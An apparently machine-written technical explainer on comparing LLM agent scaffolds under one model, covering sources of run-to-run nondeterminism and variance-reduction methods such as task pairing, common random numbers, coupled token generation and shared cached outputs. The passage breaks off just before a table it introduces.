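# Comparing LLM agent scaffolds on the same cached model outputs

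## What is compared when two scaffolds run on the same model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a test or look anything up. An LLM agent combines a language model with a second program, the scaffold, which builds the prompts, carries out the actions specified in the model's text, tracks the work so far and decides when to stop. Many authors call the scaffold the harness. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI are widely used scaffolds for programming.

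The same model can do better in one scaffold than in another, so developers compare two scaffolds, or two versions of their own, by running both with one model on a set of test tasks. Each scaffold or version is called an arm, as in a clinical trial. The model's text is partly random, so one arm may score higher because its rules are better or because it happened to receive better text, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

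### The model as a source of random text

A language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For the text $c$ so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(i \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\theta)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\theta)}$$

The number $\theta$ is the temperature. At $\theta = 1$, the formula leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026), and as $\theta$ approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1, they have probabilities of 73% and 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and at 2 it is 62% to 38%.

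A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, while a sampling decoder draws one at random according to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes this distinction when explaining randomness in agents. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text, repeating until the output ends. One unlikely token near the start can therefore lead to a quite different answer. To compare scaffolds, we only need to consider whole outputs. Given a prompt $c$, a model $m$ has a probability distribution $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c)$ over complete outputs, and each call draws one output from it.

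Researchers comparing scaffolds often cannot reduce sampling randomness by lowering the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and AWS's model page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only value that model accepts.

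### The scaffold as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a definition that makes the division of labour exact. A scaffold $h$ is a triple of procedures $(C_h, U_h, T_h)$. Starting from the initial state $s_0$ of a task $x$, and for as long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$, the loop repeats three operations. First $C$ builds the context, meaning the prompt $c_t$, from the current state:

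$$c_t = C_h(s_t)$$

The model then draws an output $a_t$ for that prompt:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Finally $U$ executes the action in the output, collects the result $o_t$ and updates the state:

$$(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U_h(s_t, a_t, x)$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the run's history and files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. $T$ returns 0 to continue and 1 to stop. The agent is the pair $(m, h)$, and a grader gives its run a score $Y$ between 0 and 1.

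In a hypothetical example of the loop, an agent has to fix a calendar function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. (Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.) The grader has hidden tests for the fix. The starting state contains the bug report, the repository, an empty history and a budget of 30 steps.

1. $C$ joins the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the bug report into a prompt. The model outputs a command that searches the repository for "leap". $U$ runs the search, adds the command and its result to the history and takes one step off the budget. $T$ finds budget left and no completion signal, so it returns 0.
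2. $C$ builds a new prompt, now with the search result at the end. The model outputs a command to open the calendar file, and $U$ adds the file's text to the history.
3. The model outputs an edit. Say that 60% of the outputs it might draw here contain the full rule and the other 40% exclude every century year, 2000 included. $U$ writes whichever edit arrives into the file.
4. The model outputs a completion signal and $T$ returns 1. The hidden tests pass if the edit had the full rule, and $Y = 1$. Otherwise $Y = 0$.

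A trajectory is the full sequence of prompts, model outputs, actions and tool results in one run on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) writes the trajectory as a single string that joins the starting prompt, each model response and each tool response in order. It includes the tool responses because they also affect what the model writes next. A single string works for scaffolds that only append to the history. If a scaffold rewrites or shortens old turns, a complete record has to keep each prompt separately.

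Sources define "scaffold" and "harness" differently. *SIA* (2026) uses both terms for every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the system prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what constructs the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what handles everything afterwards. Anthropic also distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, a separate system that hands out tasks, records runs and grades them. Here, "scaffold" covers all of $C$, $U$ and $T$ and excludes the evaluation harness.

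A scaffold's execution structure is its set of rules for ordering, repeating, checking, selecting and stopping, as distinct from the text the model produces. Rewording the system prompt changes the scaffold but not its execution structure. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found that seven rely mainly on a plain loop like the one above, in which the model picks each next action. Agentless is a fixed pipeline that generates 20 candidate repairs by default and selects one by majority vote. Others search a tree of alternative actions. Eleven of the 13 combine more than one of these patterns.

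### Pairs that differ in one procedure

Whole scaffolds usually differ in all three procedures, but it is easier to see what a comparison can show when the arms differ in only one.

To compare two versions of $C$, one arm can put the entire history into every prompt while the other replaces old turns with a summary once the history grows long. Among the scaffolds that Rombaut examined, mini-swe-agent sends its history unfiltered and crashes if it exceeds the model's limit, while Codex CLI, OpenHands and several others have a model write a summary when the history passes a threshold. The two arms also differ slightly in $U$, because Wang and colleagues count the extra model call that writes the summary as part of $U$, but $C$ still determines what the main model reads at the next step.

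Adding a retry after a failed test changes $U$. In the first arm, $U$ only writes the model's edit to the file. In the second, $U$ also runs the project's own tests after each edit, and if one fails, it adds the error message to the history so the model can try again. Aider, a coding tool in which the user chooses the files, has a retry loop like this with a limit on the number of repeats. On the leap-year task, the retry would let the model redo the 40% of edits that are faulty, provided that the project's tests cover the year 2000.

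The simplest pair differs in the step limit $T$, which is 30 in one arm and 60 in the other. The longer limit can affect only tasks still unfinished at step 30, so it cannot affect the leap-year run, which takes four steps.

Benchmarks usually compare models, but these comparisons test scaffolds. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a comparison of models needs a shared scaffold, and that a gain from a better planning structure is a real advance in the agent system but does not by itself show that the model is more capable. A comparison of scaffolds needs a shared model for the same reason. Rombaut points to a published study that lacked one. It compared trajectories of OpenHands running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with trajectories of Prometheus running on DeepSeek-V3, so no one can tell whether the scaffold or the model produced a given difference. Besides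 the model, Wang and colleagues hold the tasks, serving software, context window and time limit fixed.

### A better rule or a luckier draw

Even with all of that held fixed, the two arms draw their outputs separately. Suppose the arms with limits of 30 and 60 steps each run once on the leap-year task, where their rules are equivalent and each has a 60% chance of success. The probability that exactly one of them succeeds is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. The longer limit appears to help in 24% of such comparisons and to do harm in another 24%.

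More tasks dilute the problem without removing it. The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task $i$, which no one observes directly. Bjarnason and colleagues note that most researchers run the agent once per task and report the fraction of tasks it solved. This fraction is a noisy estimate of pass@1 and is often also called pass@1. On 100 independent tasks like the leap-year one, the difference in this fraction between two equivalent arms would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

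Scores on real tasks also vary from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds, ten times per configuration, on the 500 software issues of the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. Within each configuration, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. One model, DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, averaged 31.4% in their minimal scaffold, nano-agent, with single runs from 28.8% to 32.4%. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold it was trained in, it averaged 34.4%, with runs from 31.6% to 37.0%. R2E-Gym was 3.0 points ahead on average, but a team that ran each scaffold once could have found it anywhere from 0.8 points behind to 8.2 points ahead. Chance alone could easily produce a reported improvement from 31% to 33% based on one run each.

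Scores can vary far more on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in web applications, reports a task on which one model's score ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across repeated runs, although the software was reset to the same state before each run.

### Giving both arms the same draw

One remedy is to record the model's outputs and reuse them. The first time either arm sends a request, a program stores the model's complete output. When the other arm sends the same request, it receives the stored output instead of a new draw. On the leap-year task, both step-limit arms would then receive the same edit and both would pass or both would fail, which removes the spurious difference. Sharing does not make either arm's own score more accurate, though. If the stored edit is faulty, both arms fail a task that each would solve 60% of the time. The arms can also share outputs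 only while their requests match. The retry arm's requests change after the first failed test and the summary arm's change after the first summary. After that, each arm needs its own outputs.

The store in this scheme is an output cache, which is easily confused with another kind of cache that model providers sell. *Caching*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, treats the two separately. Inspect's local cache keeps model outputs and returns one when a request's model, messages and other settings are identical to those of an earlier call.

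A provider prompt cache can store the intermediate results, called key-value states, that a model computes as it reads a prompt and uses to generate its response. It does not store the response itself. When a later request begins with the same text, the model can reuse the stored results for that text instead of recomputing them. This saves time and money. OpenAI charges at most a tenth of the ordinary input price for reused tokens on its recent models. But the model still generates a new response, and OpenAI warns in its documentation that identical requests may produce different outputs. Prompt caching therefore makes a scaffold comparison cheaper without reducing its noise, and "cached tokens" in a usage log are not evidence that both scaffolds received the same model outputs.

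The output cache has to match requests exactly. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes semantic caches, which store pairs of prompts and outputs on the assumption that differently worded prompts with a similar intent call for similar answers. That may suit a customer-service chatbot, but in a scaffold comparison, the few words that differ between two prompts may be the change being tested. A cache that ignored those words would return the same output for both scaffolds and hide the effect of the change.

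## Why repeated runs differ, even at temperature zero

At each step, a sampling decoder draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on that interval, and takes the token whose stretch contains $u$. In the two-token example above, with probabilities of 73% and 27%, any $u$ below 0.73 selects the first token. A seed is a starting value that fixes the series of random numbers, so two runs with the same seed get the same $u$ at every step. At temperature zero, servers switch to greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. Both methods should repeat exactly as long as the model computes the same probabilities from the same prompt, but on real servers it often does not.

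### How rounding changes a token

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. The 16-bit format FP16, for instance, can represent only the even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Starting at 2,048 and adding 1 twice gives 2,048, because rounding discards each 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A model's token scores come from long sums, and a server may split up those sums differently from one request to the next.

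The resulting differences are small and matter mostly where two tokens are nearly tied. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how model servers reuse earlier work, compared two ways of computing the same prompts with a 4-bit version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The greedy choice changed at 19 of the 42 positions where the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, and at none of the 8,038 where they were more than 3 apart. Only about 0.6% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, but agents produce many thousands of tokens.

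Runs that sample with the same seed can still differ. If rounding lowers the first token's probability from 0.7311 to 0.7309, a random draw of 0.7310 selects the second token instead of the first.

### Batches, software and hardware

Servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the processor arranges its sums. The number of requests arriving at a server changes unpredictably, and the batch size changes with it. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that names this as the main reason nearly all model services give varying answers. Horace He and colleagues reject the popular explanation that processor cores finish in a random order and add up their results as they arrive, because the usual computation does not add results that way.

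Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, sent one prompt to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, under five batch conditions with greedy decoding. In the first trial with Qwen3-8B, one output differed from the single-request output starting at token 58, but five further trials showed no differences. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave three or four distinct outputs across the five conditions in every trial. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that batching can change an answer but provides little evidence of how often.

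Verma does report how often a change of software alters the output. vLLM offers several interchangeable routines for attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. On 256 school-level maths problems, switching routines changed the greedy output for 55% of problems with Qwen3-8B, 43% with Mistral-7B and 39% with Llama-3.1-8B. Rerunning Qwen3-8B with the same routine changed fewer than 1%. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the type and number of graphics processors also altered responses and benchmark scores.

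### Reusing stored computation

The local equivalent of the provider prompt cache described earlier is usually called prefix caching. It matters especially for agents, which resend nearly the same long history at every step. With prefix caching on, the server keeps the key-value states it computed token by token as the model wrote, instead of recomputing them in large blocks when the text returns in the next prompt. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

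*Same Request, Different Answer* measured the consequences on 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks, each taking about ten requests. The experiment used greedy decoding and a fixed seed, and it sent requests one at a time, which rules out batching as a cause. It covered vLLM and llama.cpp, another open-source program, with three models and several levels of weight compression. Turning on the cache changed the agent's trajectory on 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the configuration.

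Lorup's experiment isolates the cause more directly. Lorup stopped a 14-billion-parameter model partway through its responses to 200 graduate-level science questions. The model then continued each response twice, once from the key-value states left by live generation and once from states recomputed from the same tokens. The two continuations differed for 166 of the 200 questions in the 16-bit format BF16 and for none in 32-bit arithmetic. When Lorup swapped the stored states between the two continuations, each followed the states it had received in all 24 divergent cases tested, and in all 43 with a later version of the model.

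The table lists the 2026 measurements that compare reused states with recomputed ones. All the rates are for greedy decoding, but they cannot be used to rank the models or programs because the tasks and output lengths differ.

| Study | Model and number format | Software | Task | Outputs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Request, Different Answer* | Qwen2.5-7B, 16-bit | llama.cpp | tool use | 37.4% |
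| *Same Request, Different Answer* | Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | llama.cpp | tool use | 59.5% |
| *Same Request, Different Answer* | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | llama.cpp | tool use | 82.5% |
| *Same Request, Different Answer* | Qwen2.5-7B, 16-bit | vLLM | tool use | 62.5% |
| *Same Request, Different Answer* | Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit | vLLM | tool use | 53.8% |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | vLLM | maths | 46.9% |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM | maths | 43.3% |
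| Verma | Qwen3.5-9B | vLLM | maths | 33.9% |
| Lorup | 14B model based on Qwen2.5, 16-bit | Transformers | science | 83.0% |
| Lorup | the same model, 32-bit | Transformers | science | 0% |

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, report a still higher rate. With three open models in FP16, all 31,500 pairs of outputs differed, while a 32-bit check on shorter outputs again found no changed tokens. Accuracy was higher with the cache on in eight of nine conditions, but this result is weak because they cut responses off at 128 tokens and accuracy was always between 1% and 7%. The other three studies found no consistent shift in accuracy. In Lorup's 16-bit test, 20 answers changed between right and wrong, yet the totals were 93 and 95 correct out of 200. So far, cache reuse seems to add noise to scores but not bias.

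Longer tasks give a small disturbance more chances to change an output. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that the cache changed only 3.5% of outputs on single maths questions at 16-bit precision. If each output in a ten-request task had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of such tasks would have at least one changed output, which is not far from the 37.4% observed for tool use.

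### From one token to a different outcome

When an agent generates one different token, its next action can change, and so can every later prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a task to add a way to loop directly over the pages of Django's Paginator class. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, in the same scaffold, produced identical text for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run began a plan to search for the class, and the other began a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The scaffold added different search results to the two histories, so every later prompt differed. The first run put its new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, and the second solved the task. Each run made many more choices after token 94, so these two runs are not enough to prove that this token decided the outcome.

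Repeated runs usually split early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token, counting from the end of the shared prompt, was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. Greedy decoding delayed the split, but it typically still occurred within the first few percent of the trajectory. The agent has probably not used a tool by then, so most of these splits must begin in the model's server. Tools can add variation later, for example through timing.

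The full study covers each pairing of model and scaffold at two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for programming, ran on self-hosted vLLM servers. The third model, Devstral-2, ran on Mistral's hosted service. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

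| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
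| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Three of the six standard deviations at temperature zero are above 1.5 points, and none is smaller than its counterpart at the recommended temperature. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so these results do not show that greedy decoding adds noise, but they give no sign that it removes any. With Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, the best and worst single runs were 5.4 points apart, near the top of the range given earlier.

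### Greedy decoding can measure a different agent

The means in the table are a separate reason for caution. Temperature zero made almost no difference to Devstral-2's mean, but it lowered DeepSWE-preview's by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. Testing DeepSWE-preview at temperature zero would therefore be a poor guide to how it performs when deployed at its recommended temperature.

Temperature also changes the comparison between scaffolds. With DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, R2E-Gym leads nano-agent by 3.0 points, or about five standard errors. At temperature zero, it trails by 1.2 points, or about two standard errors. Whether R2E-Gym is worse under greedy decoding remains uncertain. A scaffold comparison should therefore use the temperature at which the agent will run, even if another setting is easier to repeat.

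### Settings that gave exact repetition

Exact repetition is possible on a self-hosted server. With prefix caching off and requests sent one at a time, *Same Request, Different Answer* reproduced all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities across its ten configurations. Those tests used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, so the result may not hold for a large shared service.

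With caching on, whether a repeated run gave the same results depended on what the server had processed before. Besides its prefix cache, llama.cpp by default keeps a second store of whole conversations. With both active, 31 of 80 tasks changed between two passes through the same sequence. Disabling the second store cut this to 1, the first task, which had started from an empty cache only on the first pass. Requests took about 5% longer without the second store, and three times as long when the server recomputed every prompt. On vLLM, none of the 80 tasks changed when each pass started on a fresh server, but between 7 and 22 changed when passes shared one server process.

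Restoring the cache to a known state before each request also gave exact repetition in every weight format and session tested. Although each method was repeatable, the cached and recomputed answers differed on between 2 and 60 of 100 maths problems, so a run with the cache could not substitute for a run without it.

Another approach is to keep the order of the sums the same whatever the batch. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, an optional mode does this and makes outputs deterministic regardless of batch size. The page includes an example that samples at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed. Test results for this mode are mostly favorable. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, continued responses from a midpoint three times, twice from the saved state and once by sending the text again. The results differed under ordinary settings but were identical in batch-invariant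 mode. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* retested 55 cases in which batching had appeared to change the safety or capability label of a response. The change recurred in 22 cases on standard vLLM and in none with the mode enabled. However, when Lorup tried the mode with a model that vLLM lists as tested, only 7 of 10 outputs stayed the same after a second request joined the batch. The vLLM project still classed the mode as a beta feature at the time, so it is worth testing on the actual server before relying on it.

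### What a seed can promise

On a local server, a fixed seed or temperature zero can reproduce an output if the batch, cache state, software and hardware are also the same. Verma's list of what to record for exact replay includes the prompt's bytes, the driver version and the other requests in the batch, but even recording everything on the list doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

Customers of a hosted service control almost none of these conditions. Anthropic warns in *Method*, a reference page for programmers, that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0. Its newer models do not accept that setting, as noted above. Cohere promises in *Predictable Outputs* that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. A comparison that takes several weeks could easily run into such an update.

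Storing the output avoids these conditions because the model does not run again. A program that reads a saved response gets the same tokens whatever the server's load or cache state, even after the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. This works at any temperature, so researchers can keep the deployed agent's settings.

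## How pairing reduces the noise in a difference

Sharing stored outputs between two scaffolds reduces the noise in their difference to the extent that it makes them succeed and fail on the same tasks. The formula for the variance of a difference gives the size of this reduction.

### The variance of a difference

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two arms' scores on a randomly chosen task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be their means. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For the difference between the scores it is

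$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = E\big[\big((A-\mu_A)-(B-\mu_B)\big)^2\big]$$

and multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = E[(A-\mu_A)(B-\mu_B)]$, is positive when the arms tend to succeed on the same occasions. If the scores are independent, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances.

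On the leap-year task, each arm succeeds with probability 0.6, so each score has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If the outputs are independent, the difference between the two scores has a variance of 0.48. If both arms always receive the same edit, the covariance is also 0.24 and the variance of the difference is zero.

The standard error of the average difference over $N$ independent tasks is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(A-B)/N}$. A covariance that removes three quarters of the variance halves this error, as would using four times as many tasks. Researchers can create covariance by giving both arms the same tasks, random numbers or outputs.

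### The same tasks

Some tasks are hard for almost any scaffold, so if each arm ran on different tasks, one arm could score higher just because its tasks were easier. Task pairing prevents this by running both arms on the same tasks and subtracting their scores task by task.

Random outputs still add noise, and the law of total variance separates the two sources. Let $D$ be the difference between the arms on one task, with one run each. On a given task, $D$ has a mean $E[D \mid \text{task}]$ and varies around it with variance $\mathrm{Var}(D \mid \text{task})$. Averaging $K$ independent repetitions divides that variance by $K$. The mean difference $\bar{D}$ over $N$ tasks then has variance

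$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\mathrm{Var}\big(E[D \mid \text{task}]\big) + \frac{E\big(\mathrm{Var}(D \mid \text{task})\big)}{K}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the data variance, which comes from the choice of tasks. The expected variance in the second term is the prediction variance, which comes from random outputs on a fixed task. Adding tasks reduces the contribution of both, but repeating runs reduces only that of the prediction variance. The data variance can be ignored only if the conclusions are limited to these particular tasks and don't extend to similar ones.

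The covariance splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[A \mid \text{task}],\, E[B \mid \text{task}]\big) + E\big(\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid \text{task})\big)$$

Task pairing reduces noise through the first term. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the second term is zero when the arms draw their outputs independently, so task pairing alone cannot reduce the prediction variance. Shared random numbers and shared outputs can reduce it because they make the second term positive.

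The gain depends on how large the prediction variance is. Wang measured the noise in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the tasks are paired. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the data was typically less than half of that from the predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed the larger source from prediction noise to data noise, while the total stayed about the same.

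Wang calculates that for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the gap between their scores must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. These figures compare different models, but many of the same tasks are probably hard for two scaffolds around one model, so I expect a similar pattern.

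Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. That is 2.2 points for a 50% score on 500 tasks. The rule fits a model in which the chances of success on different tasks follow a $\mathrm{Beta}(p, 1-p)$ distribution, with many tasks near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. In this model, half the variance of a single score comes from the tasks and half from the outputs. If two arms have the same chances on each task, the variance from the tasks cancels in the difference, and the variance from the two arms' outputs adds up to $p(1-p)$.

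The results of Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough check of the Beta model. For their six configurations, the model predicts standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points across repeated scores on the same 500 tasks. The measured values were 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures, so the model may overstate the noise a little.

### The same random numbers

Common random numbers is a simulation technique that gives the compared systems the same random inputs, so that shared noise cancels in the difference. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain it in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* with a simulated epidemic. Each possible infection has a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, and the person becomes infected if $U$ is below their risk. Suppose the risk is 30% without a vaccine and 10% with it. If $U$ is below 0.1, the person becomes infected in both simulations. If $U$ is between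 0.1 and 0.3, the vaccine prevents the infection, and if it is above 0.3, there is no infection to prevent. If each simulation drew its own independent number, the vaccine would appear to cause an infection in 7% of cases, which cannot happen with a common $U$.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that aligning random numbers cut the number of simulations needed for a given standard error more than tenfold in some applications.

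Reusing a seed is often not enough, because it does not fix which event receives which random number. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a placebo vaccine. The simulation still draws an extra number for each recipient to check whether the vaccine worked, which shifts every later number to a different event. The simulations with and without the vaccine then diverge, even though the vaccine has no effect. To prevent this, they calculate each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as a contact between two particular people at a particular time.

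An agent's tools can also be a source of randomness. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) applied pairing to a 2-billion-parameter model in a simulated back office, where each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault. Runs of the same task either had separate fault schedules or shared one. The schedule tied each fault to the tool, the record involved and the number of earlier repeats, so rewording a request did not change whether it met a fault.

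Let $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ be the variance in reward that the fault schedule explains and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ the remaining variance. Sharing the schedule lowers the variance of the difference between two runs from $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ to $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$. Sakib estimated that the schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% after it. Sharing it would therefore remove a third to a half of the variance of the difference, even though the model's outputs remain independent. The faults were deliberately frequent, so the reduction would be smaller with reliable tools.

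Researchers can also share the random numbers that select a model's tokens. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, do this for two models that answer the same prompt:

1. Each model computes a probability $p_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary.
2. A random number generator draws one noise value $g_t$ per token from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Both models use the same values.
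3. Each sampler selects the token with the highest $\log p_t + g_t$.
4. Each model adds its token to its own text, and the process repeats with new noise.

Taken alone, each model still selects token $t$ with probability exactly $p_t$, so sharing the noise changes only the relationship between the two outputs. Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the other gives them 62% and 38%. Independent draws would differ 44% of the time, but draws with shared noise differ only 11%, which is the gap between 73% and 62%.

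This gap is the total variation distance $\delta$ between the two distributions. No method can make the draws agree with probability above $1-\delta$. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) proves that with shared Gumbel noise they agree with probability at least $(1-\delta)/(1+\delta)$. But small differences accumulate over a long output. If $\delta$ is 1% at every token, two samplers that work token by token have at most a 37% chance of producing the same 100 tokens.

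Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured savings that follow this pattern. They compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in computer science. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples than independent generation to estimate the difference with an error of about 3.4 points. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models. On maths and programming problems with longer answers, some dissimilar pairs had essentially uncorrelated scores, and coupling did not reduce the number of samples they needed.

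*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) couples whole outputs as well as single tokens. The method draws an output $X$ from the first model and reuses it for the second with probability $\min(1, p_2(X)/p_1(X))$. Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the outputs where $p_2$ exceeds $p_1$, with probability proportional to $p_2 - p_1$. Each model's outputs still follow its own distribution, and the two models' outputs match as often as those distributions allow.

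The tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three versions of it saved during further training. Sharing token noise lowered the overall standard error to 83–88% of its value under independent sampling, and coupling whole outputs lowered it to 72–77%. Agreement fell as training changed the model. After 10 training steps, 60–80% of the distinct responses cancelled out of the comparison with the original model, but after 250 steps only 6–7% did.

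Two scaffolds around one model differ in their prompts rather than in the model, but the same mathematics applies because only the output probabilities matter. Shared noise might therefore preserve some correlation after a small change in wording, when an output cache would have no match. Using shared noise requires access to the model's token probabilities, which limits it mostly to open models and providers' own tests.

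### The same outputs

Two arms that send the same request can share the complete output without access to probabilities. For example, suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and a base scaffold solves each with probability 0.5. A second scaffold adds a checking step after the base scaffold's finished answer. The check turns 5% of all runs from failures into successes and 1% from successes into failures, so the second scaffold's success rate is 54%, a gain of 4 percentage points.

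With independent outputs, the scores have variances of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and $0.54 \times 0.46 = 0.2484$. The standard error of the measured gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 + 0.2484}{500}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. With shared outputs, both scaffolds start from the same answer, so they differ only where the check changes the result. The difference is +1 in 5% of runs, −1 in 1% and 0 in the other 94%. Its variance is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so the standard error is

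$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.01 - 0.04^2}{500}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 points. The covariance formula gives the same answer. Both scaffolds succeed in 49% of runs, so the covariance is $0.49 - 0.5 \times 0.54 = 0.22$, and $0.4984 - 2 \times 0.22 = 0.0584$.

The improvement is easier to see in the discordant tasks, which one scaffold solves and the other fails. With independent outputs, there are about 250, of which the checking scaffold wins 135 and loses 115 on average. Most of these wins and losses are unrelated to the check. With shared outputs, there are about 30, of which it wins 25 and loses 5. The expected net gain is 20 tasks either way, but the independent comparison would rank the better scaffold lower about one time in ten. Reducing its standard error to 1.1 points would take about 8.5 times as many runs.

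This example favours sharing because the base scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each task. Suppose instead that it always solves 250 of the tasks and always fails the other 250. The check still rescues 10% of failed answers and spoils 2% of correct ones, so the overall rates are unchanged. A new output from the base scaffold would now always get the same score as the stored one, so sharing the stored output would not reduce the noise any further. If the outcomes were nearly certain, sharing would reduce it only very slightly.

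Real benchmarks probably lie between these extremes. The middle row of the table assumes the base scaffold's chances of success follow Wang's Beta model and uses the same check. All values are standard errors in percentage points, for 500 tasks per arm and one run per task.

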